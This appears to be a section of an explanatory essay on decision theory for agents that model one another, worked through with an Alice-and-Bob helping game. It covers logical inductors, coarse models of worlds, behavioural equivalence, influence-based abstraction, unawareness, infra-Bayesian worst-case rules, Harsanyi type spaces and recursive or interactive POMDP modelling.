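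Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties they or earlier writers have wanted from a reasoner who is uncertain about logic, and prove that their algorithm, a logical inductor, has the first twelve. No algorithm could have all seventeen. One of the missing properties is that belief in "every number has property F" should approach certainty as the reasoner checks more numbers. A logical inductor may never become certain that a program runs forever if the axioms cannot prove it, but it learns not to expect the program to halt within any number of steps it can compute.

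### Pricing Bob's choice

These guarantees apply to Bob only if he is part of a series, so suppose Alice meets a new opponent every day. The code of Bobₙ, her opponent on day n, is quick to write down but takes much longer than n days to run. On day n, Alice needs to assign a probability to "Bobₙ helps".

If all these programs help, her price approaches 1. If 60% of them help and no efficient rule can distinguish them from the rest, it approaches 0.6, the base rate she could have used without looking at Bob's reasoning. Her price can also depend on his code. Suppose Bobₙ provably helps whenever a certain subroutine returns "yes". Then Alice's price for "Bobₙ helps" will eventually be at least her price for "the subroutine returns 'yes'", minus an error that shrinks to zero. So anything traders can learn about the subroutine affects her price for Bob.

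Alice can calculate p and q, her probabilities that Bob helps if she helps and if she refuses, from three prices. Suppose "Alice helps" and "Bob helps" are each priced at 0.50, and "both help" is priced at 0.40. Then p = 0.40/0.50 = 0.8, and q = (0.50 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.2. The difference of 0.6 is above the threshold of one third, so she helps. If the process can prove that each day's Bob makes the same choice as that day's Alice, the three prices converge on one another. Then p approaches 1 and q approaches 0, as long as the price of "Alice helps" stays well away from 0 and 1.

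Early in trading, dividing the price of "A and B" by the price of B can give a probability above 1, because the prices may not yet follow the logic of "and". *Logical Induction* gives an example in which "A and B" is priced at 0.12 and B at 0.01. The probability of A given B would be 12, so the definition caps it at 1.

Bob may also reason about Alice's price. Suppose he has time to compute her market, looks up her day-n price for "Bobₙ helps", and helps exactly when that price is below 0.80. A price reliably below 0.80 would be too low, because he would help, and a price reliably above 0.80 would be too high, because he would refuse. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that in such cases the price converges to 0.80, ending up so close that traders can't tell which side it is on. Bob then appears 80% likely to help under any efficient test. If Alice's own act gives her no further evidence about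 him, p and q are both about 0.8, and she refuses because refusing has an expected payoff of 2.4, compared with 1.4 for helping.

If Bob instead helped only when Alice's price was above 0.50, prices near 1 and near 0 would both be correct, because he would help at the first and refuse at the second. Traders could not exploit either price, so the criterion is compatible with both. The guarantees make Alice's beliefs about this Bob accurate, but they don't determine which of the two outcomes she gets.

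In both examples, Bob reads a price that Alice has already set. The problem is harder if Bob also has a market and each of them needs the other's finished price before setting their own. Reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that may consult the same oracle, are one approach to this problem.

### Limits of the guarantees

All the guarantees concern the long run, and there is no general bound on how long that is. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one even if its prices are changed on finitely many days. The market would still meet the criterion if every price were set to 0 on each of the first billion days. If Alice and Bob play the helping game once, on a given day, the criterion implies nothing about whether her price for his choice is good.

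Mercier and colleagues make the related complaint that when a program can only approach a probability in the limit, there is no guarantee of how fast its estimates improve. Statisticians also rely on long-run results, but large-sample theory gives them some guarantee of this kind.

A track record can be a poor test of the prices. In one example from *Logical Induction*, a single unpredictable digit of π decides the truth of one sentence, the next digit decides ten, the next a hundred, and so on. A price of 0.50 is right for each sentence, but after a billion sentences in a row have turned out true, the market's record looks terrible. Alice would have the same trouble if her opponents came in ever larger groups of identical programs, because a thousand copies of one Bob are evidence about only one program.

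The algorithm also requires far too much computation to run in practice. It tests possible sets of prices one by one against every combination of truth values for the sentences the traders bet on. With 20 sentences, that is 1,048,576 combinations for each set of prices. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" in *Logical Induction*. The algorithm also has no way to choose which questions to work on, so Alice can't direct its computation toward Bob.

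Another limit affects decisions directly. Suppose Alice refuses every day, so the prices of "Alice helps" and "both help" approach 0. If the price of "Alice helps" is 0.001, then p, the ratio of the second price to the first, is 0.9 when "both help" is priced at 0.0009 and 0.1 when it is priced at 0.0001. The guarantees limit the differences between prices, so they barely constrain the ratio when both prices are this close to 0. Traders also have little reason to correct it. A trader who thinks 0.1 is too low can buy one share of "both help" and sell a tenth of a share of "Alice helps" at no net cost. But once the process proves that Alice refuses, both shares are worthless, so the trader gains nothing.

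Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning a logical inductor's prices on a sentence yields a logical inductor for the axioms plus that sentence. But if the axioms already refute the sentence, the combined theory is inconsistent. The deductive process then eventually rules out every world, leaving none in which to judge a trader's gains. So when Alice provably doesn't help, the theorem gives no assurance about what Bob would do if she did.

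The value of p still matters to her, because with q at 0.3 she would help if p were 0.9 and refuse if it were 0.1. Two agents can also disagree indefinitely about what would follow from an act that neither ever takes.

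## Coarse models of worlds and what they cost

Alice can't work out every fact about Bob, so her model has to leave most of them out. A coarse model treats many detailed worlds as one case. This may do no harm, or it may make her choose the wrong act, and she often can't tell which without working out some of the missing detail.

### Small worlds

Leonard Savage derived expected utility from axioms about preference in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), but he firmly held that his theory is valid only in *small worlds*. A small world is a description that ignores some of the differences between detailed states, so each of its states is a cell that contains many detailed ones. According to *Making decisions in large worlds*, Savage explained this limit with two proverbs. In a small world, the agent can always look before it leaps, because it can consider in advance where each act might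 lead, but in a large world there are some bridges it can't cross until it comes to them.

Splitting a cell can change which act has the highest expected payoff. Suppose that 60% of the programs Bob might be running always refuse, and the other 40% are *mirrors*, which help exactly when Alice does. Alice conditions on her own act, as before. If she puts all these programs in one cell and models it by its most common member, she expects −1 from helping and 0 from refusing, so she refuses. If she splits the cell in two, helping has an expected payoff of 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2, so she helps.

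She could have kept one cell and still chosen correctly if she had given it the average payoff for each act, but to calculate that average she would need to know what is in the cell. Savage recognised that an outcome treated as definite in a small world, such as playing against a typical Bob, is still a gamble in a more detailed description.

### What extra detail is worth

Even with correct averages, a coarse model can lower Alice's expected payoff, because she must choose the same act against every Bob in a cell. Suppose that half the possible Bobs are mirrors and half always refuse. If she lumps them together, helping has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and refusing has 0, so she helps. If she can tell them apart, she helps the mirrors and gets 2, and refuses the others and gets 0, so her expected payoff is 1.

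The distinction is therefore worth 0.5 to her. If finding out which kind of Bob she faces takes money or computing time worth more than that to her, she does better with the coarse model.

More generally, let m be the share of mirrors. Alice expects the larger of 0 and 3m − 1 if she lumps the Bobs together, and 2m if she tells them apart.

| Share of mirrors | Expected payoff, lumped | Expected payoff, told apart | Value of the distinction |
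|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 0.1 |

The distinction helps Alice most when a third of the Bobs are mirrors, the point where, without it, she would be indifferent between helping and refusing. It helps little when nearly all the Bobs are alike.

A partial inspection of Bob's code may be worth nothing. Suppose half the Bobs are mirrors, and a quick inspection identifies either kind correctly 60% of the time. If the inspection suggests that Bob always refuses, there is still a 40% chance that he is a mirror. Alice helps whenever that chance is above one third, so she helps anyway, as she would have without the inspection. If the inspection is right 80% of the time, a bad result leaves only a 20% chance that Bob is a mirror, so she refuses. After a good result she helps and expects 3 × 0.8 − 1 = 1.4. Good results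 come up half the time, so her overall expectation is 0.7, which is 0.2 more than without the inspection. In this example, any inspection that is right no more than two thirds of the time is worthless.

To calculate whether to look, Alice had to know the share of mirrors and the accuracy of the inspection. If she is unsure of those, she could investigate them first, but deciding whether to investigate also takes effort. At some point she has to stop without having calculated that stopping is best. Her calculation also assumes that Bob behaves the same whether or not she looks. If he can respond to what she learns, learning more may leave her worse off even if it takes no effort, as a later section explains.

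### Merging models that predict the same behaviour

Alice can safely ignore some differences between Bobs. If one Bob helps out of kindness and another for his reputation, but they always make the same choices, her payoffs are the same with either. In *Minimal Mental Models*, Pynadath and Marsella (2007) turn this observation into a procedure. They define a model of an agent as a set of possible beliefs, a set of available actions and a utility function. Solving the model produces a policy, which specifies an action for each belief. Two models are *behaviourally equivalent* if they have the same policy, and the modelling agent needs to keep only one.

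This can greatly shorten Alice's list, even the earlier one of 2²⁰⁰ versions of Bob. If his choice depends only on whether she helps, each version has one of four policies: always help, always refuse, mirror her, or do the opposite. Versions with the last policy are *contrarians*. Let h, r, m and c be the probabilities of the four policies, in that order. Then p = h + m and q = h + c, so her usual condition for helping becomes m − c > 1/3, and nothing else about Bob's code affects her choice.

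Pynadath and Marsella tested their method on a simulated school bully who decides whether to pick on a victim while another student looks on. The bully has to predict how the teacher will punish the class. His models of her differ in how much weight she gives to the interests of each of the three students. The weights are multiples of 0.1 that add up to 1, which gives 66 candidate models. The teacher can respond in seven ways to each of four situations, so she has 7⁴ = 2,401 possible policies.

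The experiment used 66 types of bully, who also differed in what they cared about. Merging behaviourally equivalent models left 58 types needing only five models of the teacher and the other eight needing four. Across all 4,356 pairings of bully and teacher, the teacher chose only eight different policies. Most of the other possible policies made no sense for her. For example, no teacher would gain by punishing the bully when he behaves and letting him off when he doesn't. The experiment assumed that the teacher had a correct model of the bully, which kept nested models out of the problem.

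Pynadath and Marsella also merge models that predict different behaviour if mistaking one for the other doesn't reduce the modelling agent's expected utility. They call this *utility equivalence*, and it reduced the bullies' lists to between two and four models. An approximate version accepts losses below a chosen threshold. At a tolerance of 10%, seven types of bully needed only one model, so they could stop modelling the teacher. Another type still needed four models at a tolerance of 25%, and removing one of them could lower its expected utility by up to half.

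Merging models by utility equivalence can lower an agent's payoff when it is uncertain which model is correct. Alice's best reply to a contrarian is to refuse, and so is her best reply to a Bob who always refuses. Mistaking a contrarian for a refuser therefore does not lower her payoff, and the test merges them. Suppose, however, that half the Bobs are mirrors and half are contrarians. She should refuse, for an expected payoff of 1.5. If she treated the contrarians as refusers, she would think she was in the earlier half-and-half example and help, for an expected payoff of 0.5. The test compares best replies to one known model at a time, but her choice under uncertainty also depends on how much better each reply is. Merging only models with identical behaviour avoids this error.

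Finding the classes may take as much work as they save. Pynadath and Marsella's procedure must solve every candidate model before comparing their policies. Zeng et al. (2011), in *Utilizing Partial Policies for Identifying Equivalence of Behavioral Models*, point out that the comparison covers whole policy trees, which grow exponentially with the number of steps. If an agent can observe one of two things after each action, a 20-step plan has 1,048,575 decision points. Zeng et al. save time by comparing only the upper part of each tree and then checking how far apart the models' beliefs are at the cut-off, but the solution may be worse.

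Alice's difficulty is more basic, since she can't compute what any version of Bob would do. Behavioural equivalence guarantees that Bob can be summarised in four classes, but it doesn't give her their probabilities.

### Replacing the rest of the system by its influence

Alice can also leave out most of the world around Bob if it affects her in only a few ways. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling, 2019) gives the example of a waiter who works with a cook. The waiter may need to know only how long the food will take, not how the cook prepares it. The paper's method, *influence-based abstraction*, builds a small model for one agent and summarises everything else by its effect on that model.

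The small model must include every variable that directly affects the agent's observations or rewards. Some variables and actions outside it will directly affect variables inside it, and these are the *influence sources*. At each step, the agent needs the probability of each possible value u of the sources. It can predict u from D, a part of its local history chosen so that remembering more of that history would not improve the prediction. The *influence point* is the collection of these conditional probabilities, I(u | D), for every step. If x is a local variable that the sources affect, and a is the agent's action, the small model predicts the next value x′ by

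Pr(x′ | x, a, D) = Σ(u) Pr(x′ | x, a, u) I(u | D).

Oliehoek and colleagues prove that the best plan in the small model achieves the same expected reward as the best plan in the full model, for any fixed policies of the other agents and any finite number of steps.

In one of their examples, a rover can cross a planet more easily once a satellite has sent it a route. The satellite decides whether to send one partly by its battery level. The rover can ignore the battery because it only needs to remember whether and when the route arrived. With 100 locations and 10 battery levels that the satellite can read exactly, their formulas give 6.4 billion states at step 5 for the full model and 700 for the rover's small model.

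The small model saves less computation once we count the work of building it. To calculate the chance that the satellite sends a route at each step, we have to track its battery and its whole history of actions and readings, which together have 32 million combinations at step 5. That number still grows exponentially with time, although we no longer have to multiply it by the rover's 100 locations.

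In another example, two robots search a house for a lost object. Each robot needs a long record of its own movements and the object's to predict where the other robot is. With 10 rooms, the unsimplified small model at step 4 has about 320 billion states, roughly four times as many as the full model. The small model becomes much smaller if the object stays put and the robots move predictably from known starting points. Oliehoek and colleagues say their abstraction is "not providing a free lunch", because calculating the influence generally requires solving a series of hard inference problems.

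Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek (2020), in *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction*, therefore consider learning an approximate influence from simulations of the full system. If h is the number of steps, R is the largest reward in absolute value, and ε is the largest error in the influence, they prove that

loss in value ≤ 2h²Rε.

The error ε is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated probabilities. For example, if the true chance that the satellite sends a route is 0.300 and the estimate is 0.305, the error is 0.01. Over 10 steps with rewards between −1 and 1, an error of 0.01 can reduce total reward by at most 2. An error of 0.1 gives a bound of 20, which is uninformative because total reward can only range from −10 to 10. In general, the bound is informative only if ε is smaller than 1/h, where h is the number of steps. Calculating the bound exactly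 is intractable for large problems because it depends on the largest error across all possible histories. However, Congeduti and colleagues found that estimates based on test error correlated well with the actual loss in their experiments.

The result for exact influence applies to other agents whose policies stay fixed. Such an agent can still respond to what it observes, and its policy may be a learning algorithm. Bob could therefore react to Alice's past moves, but his policy must stay the same whichever policy she considers. In a single round of the helping game, where he sees nothing of her choice, a fixed policy reduces his influence to one number, the probability s that he helps. Then p and q both equal s, and Alice refuses. But if Bob predicts her action from her code, his influence depends on the policy she is still choosing, so she can't calculate it in advance and treat it as part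 of the environment.

### Possibilities the agent has never considered

So far, Alice has left details out on purpose, but she may also leave something out because it has never occurred to her. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, give the example of someone having a house built who doesn't foresee that city regulations will rule out the planned driveway. He doesn't know about the rule, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know. They call this *unawareness* and prove that the usual possible-worlds model cannot represent it.

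In that model, Ω is the set of all states, and an event E is a set of states. K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows E, and U(E) is the set in which she is unaware of E. The symbol ¬ means "not". Dekel and colleagues require three things of unawareness:

- If she is unaware of E, she doesn't know E and doesn't know that she doesn't know it: U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E).
- She never knows that she is unaware of a specific event: KU(E) = ∅.
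- If she is unaware of E, she is also unaware of being unaware of it: U(E) ⊆ UU(E).

The proof takes only a few steps. Suppose Alice is unaware of E. Then she is unaware of U(E), so she doesn't know that she doesn't know U(E). But she never knows U(E), so "Alice doesn't know U(E)" is true in every state, which makes it the event Ω. There is therefore an event that is true in every state and that she doesn't know. In the standard model this is impossible, because every state she considers possible belongs to Ω. In symbols,

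U(E) ⊆ UU(E) ⊆ ¬K¬KU(E) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅.

So she is never unaware of anything.

Dropping the assumption that she always knows Ω doesn't help much. If she still knows whatever follows from what she knows, then not knowing Ω means she knows nothing, because every event implies Ω. Dekel and colleagues found an example that avoids this by dropping both assumptions. They then added a modest requirement that anyone aware of a statement knows trivial truths about it, such as "if A then A". With that requirement, an agent in a standard model who is unaware of even one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

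They trace the problem to using states both as the theorist's descriptions of how things might be and as the agent's own. If the house buyer has never thought of driveway regulations, his descriptions should leave them out, but the theorist's should include them.

Later work disputes how much the theorem rules out. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that standard models may fail for one of them but give simple accounts of the other two. In *On the state-space model of unawareness*, Rathke (2023) argues that an agent who is unaware of something violates the assumption that she always knows Ω, so the assumption can't be used to refute the standard model. He proposes a revised version that allows unawareness.

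*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) instead generalises the model to several state spaces, each with its own vocabulary, ordered from poorer to richer. A state in a rich space has a simplified counterpart in every poorer one. Suppose the only relevant statements are "Bob helps" and "someone has tampered with Bob's code". The richest space uses both statements and has four states. Two middle spaces use one statement each and have two states each. The poorest space uses neither statement and has one state. The spaces are only partially ordered, because neither middle space is richer than the other.

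If Alice has never thought of tampering, every state she considers possible belongs to the space that describes only whether Bob helps. Tampering is neither true nor false in those states, so she doesn't know whether it happened and doesn't know that she doesn't know. She still knows that Bob either helps or refuses. The proof no longer works because there is no single set of all states that she must know.

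The arrangement also limits how Alice can model other agents. If Bob has thought of tampering, he can work out that Alice hasn't, because her space is poorer than his. But Alice can only imagine a Bob whose vocabulary is no richer than her own, so the states she considers possible can't include one who is thinking about tampering.

This describes an unaware agent accurately, but it gives Alice no way to allow for tampering, since she can't assign a probability to something she can't express. At most, she might suspect she has missed something. Dekel and colleagues accept that an agent can know there is something she is unaware of, as long as she doesn't know what it is.

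### Leaving part of the world open

Alice cannot act on such a suspicion with an ordinary hypothesis. It is a single probability distribution over everything she might observe, so it has to assign probabilities even to things she doesn't understand. *Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in a series of online posts in 2020, allows hypotheses that describe only part of the world.

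For example, Alice might think Bob mirrors her on even-numbered days but have no idea what he does on odd-numbered days. She can represent this as the set of all distributions in which he mirrors her on even days, whatever he does on odd days. The hypothesis is correct if Bob's behaviour fits any distribution in the set. This condition is much easier to satisfy than realizability, which would require her to have the right description of his odd days too.

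Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, uses the established term *credal set* for a closed, convex set of distributions. "Convex" means that it contains every mixture of its members. To choose an act from a credal set κ, the agent finds the lowest expected reward of each act over the distributions in κ and picks the act for which this is highest:

best act = arg max(a) min(μ ∈ κ) E_μ[reward of a].

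Kosoy illustrates the worst-case rule with bets on balls drawn from two urns. Half the balls in the first urn are red, while the mix in the second is unknown. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they must bet on. No single probability of red in the second urn explains this, because if red is less likely than 50%, the other colour is more likely. Suppose instead that the probability of red in the second urn may be anything from 30% to 70%. A bet on either colour that pays 100 if it wins then has a worst-case value of 30, compared with 50 for the first urn. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) notes that the rule also follows from natural axioms on preferences.

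In the helping game, let p and q each have a range. Helping has a worst-case payoff of 3p_min − 1 and refusing has 3q_min, so Alice helps if p_min − q_min > 1/3. Suppose she has good reason to think that Bob will help with probability at least 0.8 if she does, and knows nothing about what he does if she refuses. Then helping has a worst-case payoff of 1.4 and refusing has 0, so she can decide to help without estimating q.

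Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, describe a family of hypotheses of this kind. For each state and step, a hypothesis specifies one recommended action and a lower limit on the sum of that action's expected reward and a measure of how good the next state is. It places no limits on the results of other actions. An agent could use such a hypothesis to act well in a world that it mostly can't describe.

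The agent still has to learn which hypothesis is correct. Researchers measure how well it learns by its *regret*, which is the total reward it could have guaranteed by knowing the correct hypothesis, minus the reward it got. If the correct hypothesis guarantees Alice 1.4 a day and she earns 1,300 in 1,000 days, her regret is 1,400 − 1,300 = 100. If a bound on her regret grows more slowly than the number of days, her average shortfall goes to zero, however Bob behaves within the limits of the hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy study such bounds for robust decision problems, and the 2026 work is about how much computation the learning takes in the simpler setting of *bandits*, where the agent repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of options.

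The usual objection to choosing by the worst case is that it is too cautious. Suppose Alice thinks p could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.95 and q anywhere from 0 to 0.1. Helping has a worst-case payoff of −0.1 and refusing has 0, so she refuses. At the midpoints of the two ranges, the expected payoff is 0.875 for helping and 0.15 for refusing, so she gives up a large likely gain to avoid a small possible loss. If she knows nothing about Bob, she always refuses under this rule.

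The measure of regret has a similar weakness, because it compares the agent's earnings only with the worst-case value that the correct hypothesis guarantees. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* acknowledges that this is easier to match than a stricter standard in online learning, which measures the agent against the best hypothesis in hindsight. If the correct hypothesis guarantees only 0.2 a day from helping, Alice can earn 0.2 and have no regret, even if a cleverer strategy would have earned 2.

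Adding more precise hypotheses to the list partly solves this problem. Several hypotheses can be correct at once, because a vague one and a precise one may both fit Bob's behaviour. If a regret bound covers every hypothesis on the list, then in the long run Alice does about as well as the most favourable correct one guarantees. She is then cautious only about things that none of her correct hypotheses covers. But a longer list generally slows learning and requires more computation.

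*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) claims an advantage over standard reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards by trial and error. But it compares the agents on worst-case performance, which infra-Bayesian agents aim to maximise, so someone who thinks agents should aim for something else has little reason to change their mind.

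Regret bounds, like the guarantees for logical inductors, don't help if Alice meets Bob only once. Her choice then depends on how wide a range she gives p and q at the start.

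## Models of other agents' models: infinite regress and finite depth

The coarse models in the last section mostly ignored that Bob may be modelling Alice while she models him. Game theory has a compact way to write down all the layers of such models. A program with a deadline usually has to stop after a few layers and guess at the rest.

### How simulation gets stuck

As the first section described, if Alice and Bob each run the other's program before choosing, the runs nest without end and neither agent chooses. A limit on computing time forces the nesting to end. Suppose Alice keeps half her steps for her own reasoning and gives the other half to a simulated Bob, who divides his share in the same way. Layer k gets 2^(−k) of her computing power. If she starts with about a million steps (2²⁰), the simulated Bob gets 524,288, the Alice inside his simulation gets 262,144, and layer 10 gets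 1,024. If a program needs about 1,000 steps to do anything sensible, she can simulate ten layers, and doubling her steps adds one more.

Simulations become less accurate with depth because the simulated agents have less time to think than the real ones. The real Bob may have as many steps as Alice, but the Bob at layer 1 has half as many and the Bob at layer 3 has an eighth. If thinking longer would change his mind, the simulation mispredicts him, and the error passes to the layers above.

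Uncertainty about the programs makes this much worse. If ten candidate programs share the simulation budget at every layer, each candidate gets a twentieth of the steps that the program above it had. Alice's million steps then give each candidate about 52,000 steps at layer 1, 2,600 at layer 2 and 130 at layer 3, so she can simulate only two layers.

However many layers Alice can simulate, the program at the bottom must return an answer without simulating anyone, and Alice must choose that answer herself. Programs can also stop the nesting at random, as the next section explains.

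### Writing down every layer at once

Beliefs about beliefs also go on forever, but they can have a short description. In 1967, John Harsanyi introduced the standard one, which Siniscalchi (2007), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, calls simple and parsimonious. In it, an agent's *type* specifies its preferences and the probability it gives to each type of the other agent.

For example, suppose each player of the helping game is either ordinary or generous, where a generous player enjoys helping. The table gives the probabilities that each type of Alice assigns to Bob's types. Bob's beliefs about Alice follow the same pattern.

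| | Bob is generous | Bob is ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| **Generous Alice** | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| **Ordinary Alice** | 0.3 | 0.7 |

An ordinary Alice gives probability 0.3 to Bob being generous. She believes a generous Bob would give 0.6 to her being generous, and an ordinary Bob would give 0.3. On average, she expects him to give 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.39. Repeating the calculation gives 0.417 for the third layer, and the averages for deeper layers settle near 0.43. Four numbers therefore determine an endless hierarchy of beliefs, much as a few lines of code can specify a huge world.

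This small table leaves out most of the beliefs that Alice could have. It has no place for an Alice who gives 0.45 to Bob being generous, or for one who doubts that Bob's beliefs follow the table. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed in 1985 that, under fairly general conditions, a single space of types can include every consistent hierarchy. The construction starts with the set S of basic facts. The first layer consists of probability distributions over S, the second of distributions over S and the other agent's first layer, and so on, where each layer must agree with those below it. The result is a set of types T that satisfies

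T ≅ Δ(S × T),

where Δ means "the set of probability distributions over" and ≅ means that the two sides match one to one. Each type is a distribution over the facts and the other agent's types, and each such distribution is a type.

This shows that the endless hierarchy is a consistent object, but Alice can't search it. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005) point out in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* that there are uncountably many types but only countably many programs, so many types correspond to no program. Even when a type has a short description, Alice has to work out what an agent of that type would do.

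### What a model of beliefs cannot include

The Mertens and Zamir construction depends on restricting which beliefs are allowed. *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, by Brandenburger and Keisler, shows what goes wrong without such restrictions. Their model is simpler because it doesn't use probabilities. In each of her states, Alice considers some of Bob's states possible and rules out the rest, and Bob does the same with hers. Alice *believes* a statement about Bob if it is true in every state of his that she considers possible. She *assumes* it if she also considers possible every state of his in which it is true. An assumption is therefore her strongest belief about Bob, the one that implies all the others.

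A model is *complete* if each agent could assume any statement that might be true of the other. No model can be complete if every set of states counts as a statement. If Bob has 3 states, they form 7 non-empty sets, so Alice needs at least 7 states, one for assuming each set. Her 7 states form 127 non-empty sets, so Bob needs at least 127 states, which in turn increases the number Alice needs, and so on without end. The argument extends to infinite sets of states by Cantor's theorem, which says that a set always has more subsets than members.

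The agents might do better if they only had to assume statements they could express. Brandenburger and Keisler prove that this fails too if the agents can use first-order logic (statements built from "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some") to talk about their own model. The proof resembles the liar paradox. With Alice in the place of the paper's Ann, consider this arrangement of beliefs:

*Alice believes that Bob assumes that Alice believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.*

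Suppose Alice believes that Bob assumes that she believes his assumption is wrong. If she does believe it is wrong, then she must think he has described her belief correctly, so she doesn't believe it is wrong. If she doesn't, then she must think he has described her belief incorrectly, so she does believe it is wrong. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no model can contain this arrangement of beliefs.

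A complete model of two agents' beliefs about each other would have to include the case where Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. This case is contradictory, so every model has a hole, meaning a statement that could be true of one agent but that the other can never assume. Brandenburger and Keisler prove that a hole always occurs at one of six fairly simple statements, one of which is "Bob rules out nothing".

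Complete models still exist if the agents need only believe each statement, without assuming it. They also exist if only one of the two agents must be able to assume everything about the other, or if the language has no general negation. Brandenburger and Keisler note that Mertens and Zamir's positive result, which is about probabilities, avoids the problem through its assumptions about which beliefs are close to one another.

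The theorem means that any model Alice has of herself and Bob must omit some view that one of them might hold. The computation required is a much more immediate reason for her to stop at a finite depth.

### The Recursive Modeling Method

*A Rigorous, Operational Formalization of Recursive Modeling* (Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee, 1995) gives an early procedure for stopping the regress. In its Recursive Modeling Method, an agent writes down its own payoffs and a list of models of the other agent, each with a probability. There are three kinds of model. An *intentional* model treats the other agent as rational, with its own payoffs and its own models of others. A *sub-intentional* model treats it as a mechanism, which suits something that may turn out to be an inanimate object. A *no-information* model assigns equal probability to each of the other agent's actions.

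Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee argue that the nesting of models must end because no real agent has endless information about others. When its information runs out, the agent uses a no-information model, then solves the nested models from the bottom up.

They illustrate the method with two robots that gather information in a hazardous place. Each can go to a low observation point, where the information is worth 2, go to a high point, where it is worth 4, or stay put. Each robot's payoff is the value of all the information either robot gathers, minus a deduction for its own travel. The deduction for going to the low point is 1 for Robot 1 and 2 for Robot 2, and for the high point it is 2 for Robot 1 and 1 for Robot 2. The table gives Robot 1's payoffs.

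| | Robot 2 goes low | Robot 2 goes high | Robot 2 stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 goes low** | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| **Robot 1 goes high** | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| **Robot 1 stays** | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Trees stand between Robot 2 and the high point, and Robot 1 thinks there is a 0.1 chance that Robot 2 can see through them. Robot 1 doesn't know how Robot 2 models it, so it assigns both versions of Robot 2 a no-information model of Robot 1. A Robot 2 that can't see the high point expects 0 from going low and 1 from staying, so it stays. A Robot 2 that can see it expects 11/3 from going high, 2 from staying and 4/3 from going low, so it goes high.

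Robot 1 therefore predicts that Robot 2 will stay with probability 0.9 and go high with probability 0.1. Its own expected payoffs are 1.4 for going low, 2 for going high and 0.4 for staying, so it goes high.

Adding another layer reverses a prediction about Robot 2 but does not change Robot 1's choice. Suppose the Robot 2 that sees the high point correctly expects Robot 1 to go there. It would get 3 from going high and 4 from either alternative, so it would no longer go high. If it is equally likely to go low or stay, Robot 1's expected payoff becomes 2.1 from going high, compared with 1 from going low and 0.1 from staying, so Robot 1 still goes high. Leaving out the extra layer was therefore harmless here, but Robot 1 could find that out only by computing it.

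### Updating a nested belief

The Recursive Modeling Method covers a single decision. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi extend it to agents that act, observe and revise their beliefs over many steps. They start from the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, a standard model of one agent in a world whose state it can't see directly. The agent assigns a probability to each state and updates it after every observation. In an *interactive POMDP*, the agent assigns a probability to each combination of a physical state and a model of the other agent.

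An agent at level 0 has beliefs only about physical states and treats other agents' actions as noise. An agent at level 1 has beliefs about physical states and level-0 models of the other agent. An agent at level n models other agents at levels up to n − 1, so the recursion always ends at level 0.

Let s be the physical state, m a model of Bob, a his action and o what Alice observes, and hold her own action fixed. Her new belief in the pair (s′, m′) is proportional to

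Σ(s, m) b(s, m) Σ(a) Pr(a | m) Pr(s′ | s, a) Pr(o | s′, a) Pr(m′ | m, a, s′).

The factors cover what Bob would do under model m, how the world would change, how likely Alice's observation would then be, and how Bob's beliefs would change given what he might observe.

The main example in the paper is a game in which each agent faces two doors. Behind one is a prize worth 10 points, and behind the other is a tiger that carries a penalty of 100. An agent can open a door, or lose 1 point to listen for a growl, which seems to come from the tiger's side 85% of the time. Opening a door moves the tiger to a random side. Each agent may also hear a creak when the other opens a door, a signal that is 90% accurate.

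Suppose Alice is at level 1. She gives each side probability 0.5, knows that Bob does too, and listens. To update, she first solves Bob's problem and finds that he would also listen. She then works out what he might hear. If the tiger is on the left, which has probability 0.5, he hears it there with probability 0.85 and raises his own probability for "left" to 0.85. She gives that combination probability 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425. Finally, she uses what she heard herself, a growl from the left and no creak. She multiplies each "left" row by 0.85 and each "right" row by 0.15, then rescales so that the column adds up to 1.

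| Tiger's side | Bob's probability for "left" | Before Alice hears the growl | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
| Left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| Right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

Alice is now 85% confident that the tiger is on the left and 74.5% confident that Bob also thinks the left is more likely, although she does not know what he heard.

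A level-1 model helps an agent predict what another agent will do. In one of the paper's examples, the agent starts with no information about the other's beliefs. After one observation, its level-1 model assigns probability 0.966 to the other agent listening next. A level-0 agent, which treats the other as fixed noise, keeps using 0.8. The level-1 agent's better predictions give it a higher expected reward when there are three steps to plan for, but the two do equally well when there is only one.

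### What each level costs and what it misses

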